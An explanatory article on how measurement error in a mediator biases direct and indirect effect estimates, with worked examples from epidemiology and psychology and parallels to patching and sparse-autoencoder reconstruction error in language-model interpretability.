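# Measurement error in mediators and reconstruction error in learned feature dictionaries

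## Splitting an effect when the intermediate step is imperfectly measured

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Psychologists and epidemiologists use it to study how a treatment or risk factor works. It became common in the social sciences after 1986, when Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularised a simple method based on linear regression. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 125,000 citations of Baron and Kenny's article. Since about 2020, neural network researchers have used the same definitions to find which internal parts of a network mediate a given behaviour. In both fields, the result depends on how well the analyst can observe the intermediate variable.

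### A gene variant, smoking and lung cancer

Certain gene variants in 15q25, a region of chromosome 15, are more common in people with lung cancer than in people without it. The region contains genes for nicotine receptors, and carriers of the variants tend to smoke slightly more than other people. The variants could therefore raise the risk of cancer by increasing smoking, or by another route, such as making lung tissue more vulnerable to a given amount of smoke. *Statistical Methods for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Valeri, 2012) uses as a motivating example a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues compared patients with healthy controls to estimate how much of the effect goes through each route.

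Here the variant is the exposure, the cause whose effect the analyst wants to split. Smoking is the mediator, an intermediate variable through which some of the exposure's effect passes, and lung cancer is the outcome. The total effect is the average change in the outcome when the exposure changes and all the variables it affects change in response.

The variant's direct effect can be defined in two ways, which answer different questions. The controlled direct effect is the difference the variant would make to risk if everyone's mediator were set to the same value, say twenty cigarettes a day. There is one such effect for each value of the mediator. The natural direct effect is the change in risk if everyone were given the variant but each person smoked as much as they would have without it. The natural indirect effect is the change in risk if variant status were held fixed and each person's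 smoking moved from the level it would have without the variant to the level it would have with it.

In the notation of potential outcomes, $Y_a$ is the outcome a person would have if the exposure were $a$, with $a = 1$ for exposed and $a = 0$ for not, and $M_a$ is the mediator value that the same person would have. $Y_{am}$ is the outcome under exposure $a$ and mediator value $m$. With $E$ for the average over the population, the effects are

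$$TE = E[Y_{1M_1} - Y_{0M_0}], \qquad CDE(m) = E[Y_{1m} - Y_{0m}],$$

$$NDE = E[Y_{1M_0} - Y_{0M_0}], \qquad NIE = E[Y_{1M_1} - Y_{1M_0}].$$

The natural effects add up to the total because the term $Y_{1M_0}$ cancels. This term is the outcome for a person who carries the variant but smokes as much as they would without it, which no study can observe. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the same quantities in 1992 as the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl renamed them "natural" to stress that the mediator keeps its ordinary variation from person to person.

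The controlled and natural direct effects differ when the exposure and the mediator interact. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2016) note in *Causation, mediation and explanation* that the 15q25 variants do not appear to raise the risk of lung cancer in people who do not smoke. The controlled direct effect is therefore about zero at no cigarettes a day, but it may be considerable at twenty.

Interaction also produces a second version of the natural indirect effect, $E[Y_{0M_1} - Y_{0M_0}]$, which moves the mediator while the exposure stays at baseline. A pair of regressions shows the gap between the versions. With covariates $c$, VanderWeele (2015), in *Mediation Analysis*, writes

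$$E[M \mid a,c] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a + \beta_2' c,$$

$$E[Y \mid a,m,c] = \theta_0 + \theta_1 a + \theta_2 m + \theta_3 am + \theta_4' c.$$

If $\theta_3$ is zero, there is no interaction. The direct effect is then $\theta_1$, and the indirect effect is $\beta_1\theta_2$, as in the Baron and Kenny method. Here $\beta_1$ is how much the exposure shifts the mediator, and $\theta_2$ is how much each unit of the mediator shifts the outcome. If $\theta_3$ is not zero, the indirect effect is $\beta_1\theta_2$ with the exposure at baseline and $\beta_1(\theta_2 + \theta_3)$ with the exposure present. Work on neural networks nearly always uses the baseline version.

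### What the definitions take for granted

To estimate natural effects from ordinary data, an analyst has to adjust for every common cause of any two of the exposure, mediator and outcome. The exposure must also not affect any common cause of the mediator and outcome. Randomising the exposure removes its confounding with the mediator and outcome, but it does not randomise the mediator, whose relationship with the outcome may still be confounded.

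VanderWeele gives the example of a randomised trial which found that cognitive behavioural therapy reduced depressive symptoms, and in which patients in the therapy group also took more antidepressants. When the analyst regresses symptoms on therapy and antidepressant use, the drugs appear to make depression worse, probably because the patients who took them were in harder circumstances to begin with.

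Mediation analysis also assumes that the recorded mediator is the real one, though this assumption gets less attention. Schuler and colleagues include accurate measurement among the conditions for a valid mediation analysis. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach*, which compares methods in life-course epidemiology, lists the absence of measurement error, "particularly in the mediator", among the assumptions common to every approach it covers. The counterfactual definitions made mediation analysis far more flexible about interactions and curved relationships, but they did not relax this assumption.

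In the lung cancer study, the mediator was the self-reported average number of cigarettes smoked a day. With that measure, VanderWeele and colleagues found a sizeable direct effect of the variants. Pearce and Vandenbroucke doubt this finding. They argue that cigarettes a day may miss aspects of smoking that matter for the lungs, such as its duration or intensity, and that if the variants act on those, an effect that runs through tobacco will look direct. They quote Marcus Munafò and colleagues, who attribute the evidence for a direct effect to "imprecision in the measures of tobacco use and exposure". VanderWeele and colleagues had argued that their result was reasonably robust to measurement error. Pearce and Vandenbroucke reply that such a check covers errors in the number of cigarettes but does not test whether that number was the right variable.

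Other groups have split the same effect differently. In *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk*, Wang, Broderick and colleagues (2011) studied 4,343 patients and 1,479 controls. They found that each copy of a risk variant was associated with about one extra cigarette a day, and concluded that the variants act through smoking. *Role of Nicotine Dependence*, an analysis of 661 patients with lung adenocarcinoma and 1,347 controls, used nicotine dependence as the mediator and attributed about 15% of the association to it. The studies differ in their patients and methods as well as their mediators, so comparing their results can't show how much a poor measurement distorts the split. Both daily cigarette count and nicotine dependence are imperfect proxies for the smoke that reaches the lungs.

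A measure of the intermediate step can be noisy or incomplete, and both problems have counterparts in neural networks. If people misremember how much they smoke, the analyst observes $M^* = M + u$, where $M$ is the true value and $u$ is the error. Valeri shows that when $u$ is unrelated to everything else, the estimated indirect effect is usually too small and the direct effect too large. A measure can also be accurate but incomplete. For example, a perfect count of cigarettes leaves out how deeply each smoker inhales.

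### The same split inside a neural network

A language model is a neural network that computes, given some text, the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feedforward block, usually called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. Each of these components computes a vector of numbers for each token. The vector is an activation, and each entry in it is a neuron. The components' outputs add up in a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

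Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, describe their work as a first attempt to use mediation analysis to interpret language models. A group led by Mario Giulianelli had already altered a network's activations in 2018 and examined the effect on its grammar, and others had applied mediation analysis to simple models from the outside. Vig and colleagues treated the model's internal components as mediators and measured both the direct and the indirect effects.

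Vig and colleagues' running example uses the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% as the next word and "he" about 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The exposure is this change of wording, and the outcome is the ratio. They express effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's natural direct effect, they ran the model on the "man" prompt but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". To measure its natural indirect effect, they ran the model on the "nurse" prompt and set only that neuron to its value for "man".

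An analyst can compute each of these quantities by running the language model again, which takes a fraction of a second. An epidemiologist cannot observe the equivalent, a person who carries a gene variant but smokes as much as they would have without it. Epidemiologists need assumptions about confounding to infer such quantities from data in which nobody controlled the mediator, but here the analyst controls it. There is also no measurement error when the mediator is a neuron or an attention head, because its value is in the computer's memory and the analyst can copy it exactly.

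The findings of Vig and colleagues also bear on later attempts to divide an activation into parts. On a set of sentences about pronouns, changing ten of the 144 attention heads in a small version of GPT-2 matched the effect of changing all of them. Direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total, although nothing guarantees this when the indirect effect is the baseline version and the model is nonlinear. Neurons behaved quite differently from heads. In the same model, the neurons' indirect effects summed to 4.0 when the researchers changed them one at a time, but changing all the neurons together produced an indirect effect of 112.3. The indirect effect of a collection can therefore be far larger than the sum of its members' effects.

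Interpretability researchers call this kind of swap patching. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the indirect effect of a component $a$ on some measure $m$ of the output as

$$IE = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the original input and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the component's value on a contrasting input. With "The teacher" as the original and "The teachers" as the contrast, $m$ can be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", and a large effect means that the component has much to do with the choice of verb. To do this exactly for many thousands of components would take a separate run for each, so Marks and colleagues mostly estimate the effects from gradients, which give a linear approximation for many components at once.

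Sometimes there is no natural contrasting input. The analyst can then set the component to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and see what breaks; this is ablation. Patching and ablation are also the means by which researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of internal components and connections that someone proposes as the explanation of a behaviour, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. Marks and colleagues test a circuit $C$ by replacing everything outside it with averages and computing its faithfulness,

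$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model.

### Mediators that have to be learned

Measuring a neuron exactly is of limited use because single neurons seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise. The same neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A common explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by representing concepts as directions that span many neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field as a search for better mediators, from whole layers down to individual directions. It points out that a model has finitely many neurons but infinitely many directions, so researchers have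 to train an extra component to find the useful directions, and what they train may not match what the model computes.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the best-known tool of this kind. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock. For an activation $x$,

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

The vectors $v_i$ are the learned directions, and together they form the dictionary. Each number $f_i(x)$, which is zero or positive, is the strength of direction $i$ on this input. A direction together with its strength is a feature. The vector $b$ is a constant. The terms up to and including $b$ sum to the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the activation minus its reconstruction. Training favors both a small error and few active features, and because these goals conflict,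 the error does not go to zero.

SAE features soon became candidate mediators. Human raters in the study by Marks and colleagues found them much easier to interpret than neurons, and an analyst can patch or ablate a feature just as well as a neuron by changing $f_i$ and leaving the rest of the sum alone. Mueller and colleagues recommend them as a strong starting point for someone with no prior idea of how a model does a task. But they caution that SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly, and that nobody knows a model's true features in advance, so good reconstruction is only a proxy for having found them.

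A transcoder is a dictionary that takes the input of a component, typically an MLP, and predicts the component's output as a sparse sum, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input activation. The transcoder's error is therefore the part of the component's computation that it failed to reproduce.

A probe, an older and simpler tool, is a classifier or regression that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read one chosen concept, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from activations. It picks up whatever in the activations correlates with the labels, which may be something the model never uses. Vig and colleagues warn that a representation can contain information by coincidence, and Mueller and colleagues warn that probes return many false positives for this reason. A probe can also find a direction that carries only part of the concept while the model represents the rest elsewhere.

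The epidemiologists' difficulty also arises when the mediator is a feature or a concept, but in a different form. An epidemiologist cannot see the error $u$ in a participant's answer, whereas an interpretability researcher has both $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and can compute $\epsilon(x)$ for any input by subtraction. The researcher still doesn't know what the error contains or whether the features were the right variables, which is the same complaint that Pearce and Vandenbroucke made about cigarettes a day.

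The size of the error does not determine how much it biases the estimated effects either. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a related problem, in which a learned representation replaces the covariates of a mediation analysis and the mediator itself stays intact. If the representation drops one component of the covariates that is independent of the rest, the smallest achievable squared reconstruction error rises by exactly the variance of that component. The bias depends on how strongly the component influences the exposure, the mediator and the outcome, which cannot be inferred from its variance. Dropping a component with little variance can therefore cause more bias than dropping one with a lot.

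For a mediator inside a network, the difficulty fits on one line. Between an original input and a contrasting one, the activation changes by

$$x_{\text{patch}} - x_{\text{clean}} = \sum_i \left[f_i(x_{\text{patch}}) - f_i(x_{\text{clean}})\right] v_i + \left[\epsilon(x_{\text{patch}}) - \epsilon(x_{\text{clean}})\right].$$

When a dictionary or probe captures only part of a mediator, the missing part of the effect can end up in several places. An analyst who patches only the features, even all of them, leaves out the reconstruction error. The model's later layers respond to the whole activation, so any effect of the error on the output is part of the effect the activation transmits. In an analysis built on the features alone, that contribution might be counted in the direct effect, as usually happens when smoking is the mediator and smokers misreport their habits. It might instead be credited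 to features that vary with the error, or appear in a separate entry for the error, which some researchers add to their circuit diagrams. If the analyst runs the model on reconstructions instead of the real activations, the contribution may drop out of the total effect altogether.

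## Calculating the bias from a noisy mediator

For linear models without an exposure-mediator interaction, a few lines of algebra give the exact share of the indirect effect that a noisy mediator shifts to the direct effect. Valeri sets out this algebra in a chapter written with Xihong Lin and VanderWeele, which they published as an article in 2014.

Suppose researchers randomly assign half of a group of patients to a therapy. The therapy raises social support by 1 point on average ($\beta_1 = 1$), and each point of support raises well-being by 0.6 points ($\theta_2 = 0.6$). The therapy also raises well-being by 0.4 points in other ways ($\theta_1 = 0.4$). The total effect is therefore 1.0, of which 0.6 is indirect and 0.4 is direct. The researchers can't observe a patient's true level of support and have only a questionnaire score.

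### From noise to misallocation

Without the interaction term, and written for a single person, VanderWeele's two regressions are

$$M = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2' C + e, \qquad Y = \theta_0 + \theta_1 A + \theta_2 M + \theta_4' C + \varepsilon,$$

where $e$ and $\varepsilon$ are the variation that the other terms leave unexplained. The analyst observes $M^* = M + u$ in place of $M$. The derivation assumes that $u$ is classical error, which averages zero and is independent of the true value. It also assumes that the error is nondifferential: once the true mediator is given, $u$ has nothing to do with the exposure or the outcome. In the trial, patients who received the therapy, or who feel well, must be no more likely than anyone else to overstate their support.

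The first regression, of the mediator on the exposure, survives the noise. Adding $u$ to both sides of the equation for $M$ gives

$$M^* = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2' C + (e + u).$$

The noise joins the unexplained variation, so the estimate of $\beta_1$ becomes less precise but still centres on 1.

The second regression, of the outcome on the exposure and the mediator, does not survive. The analyst has to use $M^*$ as a stand-in for $M$, and the best linear prediction of $M$ from the available data is

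$$\hat{M} = \lambda M^* + (1-\lambda)(\beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2' C), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_u^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the true mediator among people with the same exposure and covariates, and $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the noise. The prediction is a weighted average of the person's own score and the average for that group. The weight on the person's score, $\lambda$, is the reliability ratio. The noisier the score, the more weight goes to the group average.

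Because the noise carries no information of its own about the outcome, the analyst's regression is what results from putting $\hat{M}$ in place of $M$ in the outcome equation. After collecting terms, the slope on the measured mediator is

$$\theta_2^* = \lambda\theta_2,$$

and the slope on the exposure is

$$\theta_1^* = \theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2\beta_1.$$

The estimated indirect effect is $\beta_1\theta_2^* = \lambda\beta_1\theta_2$. This is $(1-\lambda)\beta_1\theta_2$ less than the true indirect effect, and the estimated direct effect is too high by the same amount. In the therapy trial, the split between direct and indirect effects changes with $\lambda$ as follows.

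| Reliability ratio λ | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no noise) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0 (all noise) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With $\lambda = 0.7$, the direct effect already looks like the larger of the two.

Comparing two patients shows why the missing part is added to the exposure's slope. Suppose true support averages 0 in the control group and 1 in the therapy group, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and one patient from each group scores 1 on the questionnaire. The best prediction of the control patient's true support is 0.5, halfway between the score and the group average. For the therapy patient, the score and the group average are both 1, so the prediction is 1. The regression treats the two as equal in support, but on average they differ by 0.5 points,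 which is worth $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ points of well-being. The regression attributes those 0.3 points to the therapy, on top of the genuine 0.4.

The total effect stays correct because an analyst can estimate it without the mediator, by comparing the well-being of the two groups. VanderWeele, Valeri and Ogburn showed in 2012 that the two biased effects still combine into an unbiased total, so a correct total is no evidence that the split between direct and indirect effects is correct. Valeri adds that the total is unbiased only if the models still have the correct form after $M^*$ replaces $M$, which can fail when the exposure and mediator interact.

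Noise in the outcome does not bias the split. Hayes and Lunney (2025), in *Consequences of and Remedies for Unaccounted-for Random Measurement Error in Mediation Analysis*, point out that the same formulas hold however reliably the researcher measures the outcome. Random error in well-being scores would widen the trial's confidence intervals but would not change the expected estimates.

The same shift between the direct and indirect effects appears in a real experiment. In *Errors-in-Variables Regression as a Viable Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Hayes, Allison and Alexander (2025) reanalysed a study in which 171 people looked at pictures of either nature or cities, then reported their mood and how authentic they felt. The hypothesis was that nature improves mood, which in turn makes people feel more authentic. The mood scale had a reliability of 0.91, which is high for psychology. Even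 so, when they allowed for the measurement error, the indirect effect through mood grew and the direct effect shrank, while the total effect did not change.

### Which reliability to use

Published reliability coefficients resemble $\lambda$ but are usually higher. They estimate the marginal reliability $\rho$, which is the share of a score's variance across the whole sample that is true variance. Common estimates are Cronbach's alpha, which is based on how well a questionnaire's items agree with one another, and the correlation between scores from two sittings of the same test.

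Some of the true variance used to calculate $\rho$ comes from the exposure's effect on the mediator. In the trial, support varies partly because half the patients had the therapy. The outcome regression holds therapy constant, so it estimates the effect of support from differences between patients in the same group. True support varies less within groups than across the whole sample, but the noise is just as large.

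Hayes and Lunney write the bias in terms of $\rho$ and $r$, the correlation between the exposure and the measured mediator. Noise makes up a share $1-\rho$ of the variance of $M^*$, and the exposure leaves a share $1-r^2$ of that variance unexplained. The noise is therefore a fraction $(1-\rho)/(1-r^2)$ of what remains, and

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1-\rho}{1-r^2} = \frac{\rho - r^2}{1-r^2}.$$

If the model includes covariates, the share of variance that the exposure and covariates explain together takes the place of $r^2$.

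A one-point shift for half the patients contributes a variance of 0.25 to true support. Suppose that true support also has a variance of 0.25 within each group. A questionnaire with $\lambda = 0.7$ then has a marginal reliability of about 0.82, and one with $\lambda = 0.5$ has about 0.67. An analyst who read 0.82 in the test manual and mistook it for $\lambda$ would expect the estimated indirect effect to be 0.49, but it would be 0.42.

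The discrepancy is small when the exposure has little influence on the mediator and grows quickly as that influence gets stronger. With a marginal reliability of 0.84, $\lambda$ is 0.82 if the exposure and measured mediator correlate at 0.3, but only 0.69 if they correlate at 0.7. This is a problem for mediation analysis because a strong link from exposure to mediator is one of the two links researchers hope to find. In the extreme case, the exposure completely determines the true mediator, so no true variance is left within exposure groups. Any measurement noise then makes $\lambda$ zero and the whole effect look direct.

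### The fallible triangle

*Manifest Variable Path Analysis* (Cole and Preacher, 2014) works through the problem for path analysis, a family of methods that fits several linked regressions at once. It calls any three linked variables a "fallible triangle" if at least one of them contains measurement error. In its main example, every variable is standardised to have a variance of 1. The path from exposure to mediator is 0.40, the path from mediator to outcome is 0.50, and the direct path is 0.20. The total effect is 0.40, and half of it is indirect.

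Cole and Preacher then replace the mediator with a measure that loads 0.7 on it, meaning that the measure and the true variable correlate at 0.7. Its marginal reliability is the square of that, 0.49. Both of the mediator's correlations shrink by the same factor: the one with the exposure falls from 0.40 to 0.28, and the one with the outcome from 0.58 to 0.406. The correlation between exposure and outcome remains 0.40. The usual formula for a regression slope gives the direct path as

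$$\frac{0.40 - 0.406 \times 0.28}{1 - 0.28^2} = 0.311,$$

more than half as large again as the true 0.20. The path from mediator to outcome falls from 0.50 to 0.319.

The path from exposure to mediator has also fallen, even though the derivation above left $\beta_1$ unbiased. This path is expressed in standard deviations of the measured mediator, which noise increases, so the same shift in points is a smaller number of standard deviations. The product of the two paths does not depend on the mediator's units, and it matches the formula. A marginal reliability of 0.49 and a correlation of 0.28 give a $\lambda$ of 0.447. Multiplying this by the true indirect effect of 0.20 gives 0.089, the same as $0.28 \times 0.319$. The mediated share of the total effect has dropped from 50% to 22%.

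An equally noisy exposure would distort the mediated share much less. Cole and Preacher find that it lowers the direct path from 0.20 to 0.13 and raises the path from mediator to outcome from 0.50 to 0.54. The total effect falls to 0.28, and the mediated share rises only from 50% to about 54%.

### Full mediation that looks partial

In full mediation, the whole effect passes through the mediator, so $\theta_1$ is zero. The formula for the exposure's slope then reduces to $(1-\lambda)\theta_2\beta_1$, which is zero only if there is no noise, no effect of the exposure on the mediator, or no effect of the mediator on the outcome. Suppose the therapy worked entirely by increasing support, for a total effect of 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the analyst would find an indirect effect of 0.42 and a direct effect of 0.18, and would probably look for other ways the therapy works, even though there are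 none.

Cole and Preacher also give an example of this. The paths into and out of the mediator are 0.50 and 0.60, there is no direct path, and the measure's loading is again 0.7. Their formula gives an indirect effect of about 0.13 out of a total effect of 0.30 (the article has 0.14 because of an arithmetic error). The other 0.17 appears as a direct effect. A researcher with the right theory might fix the direct path at zero, but the model would then fit the data poorly, and the diagnostics would point to that path. The researcher would have to either report a poor fit for the correct model or free the path and report a direct effect that does not exist.

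This problem matters to geneticists because they use mediation to decide which genes influence a trait. One method, the causal inference test, checks whether a genetic variant is still associated with the trait after the analyst subtracts what the candidate mediator predicts. *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data* shows that under full mediation the leftover association is proportional to $1-D$, where $D$ is the share of the measured mediator's variance that comes from the true mediator. Any imprecision therefore leaves some association behind, but a pure change of scale does not. If all smokers reported exactly half of their cigarettes, the analyst would find half the effect of the variant on smoking and twice the effect of each cigarette, so the product of the two, which is the mediated effect, would still be correct.

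More data will not fix the split, because noise changes the value the estimates converge to. Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill (2023) tested this with simulated genetic data in *The trouble with triples*. They generated 100,000 data sets in which the mediator transmitted the whole effect, then added noise to all three variables, leaving an average correlation of 0.8 between each true variable and its measured version. They then applied a method that assumes there is no noise and chooses the most probable causal structure.

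With 200 observations per data set, the method correctly chose full mediation 41% of the time and wrongly chose partial mediation 39% of the time. It made this error more often as the samples grew, up to 88% of the time with 5,000 observations. Gastonguay and colleagues attribute the error to noise in the mediator, and prove that the measured correlations keep the pattern of full mediation if and only if the mediator has no error, regardless of noise in the other two variables. When the mediator has error, full mediation produces correlations that partial mediation among perfectly measured variables could also produce, so the correlations alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

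### Reliability in published studies

To find out how much noise is typical, Cole and Preacher reviewed 44 issues of seven American psychology journals from 2011. Of 779 articles, 91 reported a path analysis of directly measured variables. About 64% of those 91 gave no reliability for at least one variable in the model. Across the 535 variables with a reported reliability, the median was 0.84. A third of the values were below 0.80, and 8% were below 0.70. None of the articles corrected for measurement error.

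A mediator with the median reliability would lose about 18% of its indirect effect if it correlated at 0.3 with the exposure, and about 31% if it correlated at 0.7. These figures may understate the typical loss, since they rest on the variables for which researchers chose to report a reliability. The reported reliabilities are also marginal. But the survey covered path analyses in general, and not every variable was a mediator.

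Hayes and colleagues found 84 articles with mediation analyses in *Psychological Science* between 2020 and 2025. Every one reported reliabilities for the variables likely to need them, so the researchers evidently knew that their measures were noisy, but only two articles used a statistical model that allowed for the error. In 28 of the articles the exposure was probably free of error, usually because the researchers had assigned it at random. Hayes and colleagues could not say the same of the mediator in any article.

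### Mediators with two values

Many mediators in epidemiology are yes-or-no variables, such as whether someone smokes or has a low income. Error in such a variable cannot be classical, because a true "yes" can only be misrecorded as "no". Sensitivity and specificity describe the error instead. Sensitivity is the share of true cases recorded as cases, and specificity is the share of non-cases recorded as non-cases.

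Blakely, McKenzie and Carter's *Misclassification of the mediator matters when estimating indirect effects* (2013) arose from their research into whether people's social and economic position in adulthood explains why those from poorer childhoods report more psychological distress. Their only measure of the exposure was participants' memories of their parents' occupations, but they had several measures of the mediator, including education and household income. They wanted to know whether errors in the exposure or the mediator would distort the result more.

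Blakely and colleagues simulated both, using odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of the outcome among exposed people divided by the odds among unexposed people, so a value of 1 means no association. They measured mediation as the percentage by which the odds ratio's excess over 1 falls when the analyst adjusts for the mediator. In one scenario, the odds ratio was 3.08 before adjustment and 2.00 after, so the mediator accounted for $(3.08-2.00)/(3.08-1)$, or 52%, of the association. When they set the sensitivity and specificity of the mediator's measurement to 70%, the adjusted odds ratio rose to 2.89 and the mediated percentage fell to 9%.

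The loss is so large because this kind of error weakens both steps of the indirect path. With 70% sensitivity and specificity, 30% of people in each mediator category are misclassified, so the measured difference in mediator prevalence between exposed and unexposed people shrinks to 0.4 times its true size. The mediator's association with the outcome shrinks by about the same factor if about half the population has the mediator. On a difference scale, about $0.4 \times 0.4$, or 16%, of the indirect effect remains. In the simulation, which used odds ratios, 9 of the original 52 percentage points remained, or 17%.

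Applying the same error to the exposure instead had almost no effect on the mediated percentage. In a similar scenario, the odds ratio fell from 2.89 to 1.48 before adjustment and from 2.00 to 1.27 after it, but the estimated mediated percentage was 45%, close to the true value of 47%. Mixing up exposed and unexposed people dilutes the total and direct effects by similar amounts, so their ratio hardly changes even though both estimates are badly wrong. But when the exposure is rare, affecting only about 1% of people, false positives can outnumber the truly exposed, and many of the simulations then understated the mediated percentage by more than five points.

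Better measurement of the mediator reduced the bias but did not remove it. Blakely and colleagues found that, even when the mediator was measured with 95% sensitivity and specificity, the estimate understated the mediated percentage by about a fifth if half of people had the mediator. It understated the percentage by about a third if one person had the mediator for every ten without it. Errors in both variables had roughly additive effects.

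Epidemiologists have given much more attention to confounding between the mediator and the outcome than to measurement error in the mediator, and Blakely and colleagues question whether this is justified. If an analyst overlooks a common cause that doubles the odds of both the mediator and the outcome, and the exposure doubles the odds of the mediator, the omission lowers the direct odds ratio by at most 2%. If each of these effects is fivefold instead, the maximum is 20%. Misclassifying the mediator had raised the direct odds ratio by nearly half, from 2.00 to 2.89. Blakely and colleagues accept that several overlooked causes could add up to a substantial bias, whose direction may be hard to predict.

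## Checking whether the usual direction of bias holds

A noisy mediator makes the indirect effect look too small and the direct effect too large only under certain conditions. The formulas in the previous section assume that both effects run in the same direction, that exposure and mediator do not interact, that nothing confounds the mediator and outcome, and that the noise is unrelated to everything else. An analyst who treats an estimated indirect effect as a lower limit has to check these assumptions, because the bias can reverse if one fails.

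### Direct and indirect effects of opposite sign

The biased slope on the exposure can also be written as

$$\theta_1^* = \lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)(\theta_1 + \beta_1\theta_2).$$

The second bracket is the total effect. The estimated direct effect is therefore a weighted average of the true direct effect and the total effect, and more noise moves it closer to the total effect. When the direct and indirect effects are both positive, the total effect is larger than the direct effect, so the estimate is too high.

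Suppose instead that the therapy in the earlier example still raises well-being by 0.6 points through social support, but lowers it by 0.4 points in other ways, perhaps because the sessions bring up painful memories. The total effect is then 0.2 points. As the questionnaire gets noisier, the estimated direct effect moves from −0.4 toward 0.2, passing through zero.

| Reliability ratio λ | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated direct effect | Total |
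|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no noise) | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

When λ is one third, the harm disappears from the results, so the therapy appears to work entirely through support. When λ is 0.2, the harm looks like a small benefit. Hayes and Lunney note that the estimated direct effect can be larger or smaller than the real one, zero when the real one is not, or opposite in sign.

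The direct estimate can have the wrong sign only if the indirect effect is larger in magnitude than the direct effect. If the therapy did 0.6 points of harm directly and 0.4 points of good through support, the direct estimate would shrink toward −0.2 but stay negative. The estimates provide a partial check. If they have opposite signs, so do the true effects, because noise of this kind can only shift the direct estimate toward the indirect effect's sign. Estimates with the same sign are less informative, as the last row of the table shows.

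### Exposure-mediator interaction

Valeri reports a simulation in which noise made the indirect effect look too large. Each run had 10,000 people, about 40% of them exposed, and a covariate $C$ that affected both mediator and outcome. Every slope was 1, including the one on the product of exposure and mediator, and λ ranged from 1 down to 0.5. At the average value of $C$, the true direct effect was 1 and the true indirect effect, with the exposure present, was 2. With λ at two thirds, the estimates averaged about 1.59 for the direct effect and 2.08 for the indirect effect.

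Valeri explains the result as omitted-variable bias. When the outcome also depends on the product $AM$, replacing $M$ with its best prediction from the measured score, exposure and covariates adds the terms

$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_3\,(\beta_0 A + \beta_1 A^2 + \beta_2 AC).$$

For a yes-or-no exposure, $A^2$ equals $A$, so the first two terms only change the exposure's slope. The third contains $AC$, the product of exposure and covariate, which the analyst's regression leaves out. Variables that correlate with $AC$, including the measured mediator and its product with the exposure, then absorb its effect.

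The mechanism is sound, but it does not produce an overestimate in this setting. Solving the regression exactly for λ = 2/3 gives slopes of 1.59 on the exposure, 0.61 on the measured mediator and 0.80 on their product. The direct effect is 1.59, as in the simulation, but the indirect effect is 0.61 + 0.80 = 1.41, below the true value of 2. The two effects must sum to 3, because a least-squares regression that includes the exposure reproduces the average outcome in each exposure group. Valeri's simulated effects sum to 3.67, which suggests a mistake in how the simulation computed the indirect effect.

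The omitted product can inflate the indirect effect if the mediator affects the outcome in opposite directions in exposed and unexposed people. If $\theta_2$ is −0.9 and everything else in Valeri's setting stays the same, each unit of the mediator lowers the outcome by 0.9 in unexposed people and raises it by 0.1 in exposed people. The true indirect effect with the exposure present is 0.10, but the regression gives 0.15.

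Adding the product of exposure and covariate to the regression removes this problem. In Valeri's formulas for that case, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ both shrink by the factor λ, so the indirect effect does too, and the direct effect gains exactly what the indirect effect loses. Interaction between exposure and mediator therefore does not reverse the usual bias in a linear model that includes all the necessary products.

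### Binary mediators and outcomes

For a binary mediator, the usual direction holds more generally. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2012) studied this case without assuming a particular regression model. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) summarises the known result that nondifferential misclassification leads analysts to overestimate the natural direct effect and underestimate the natural indirect effect.

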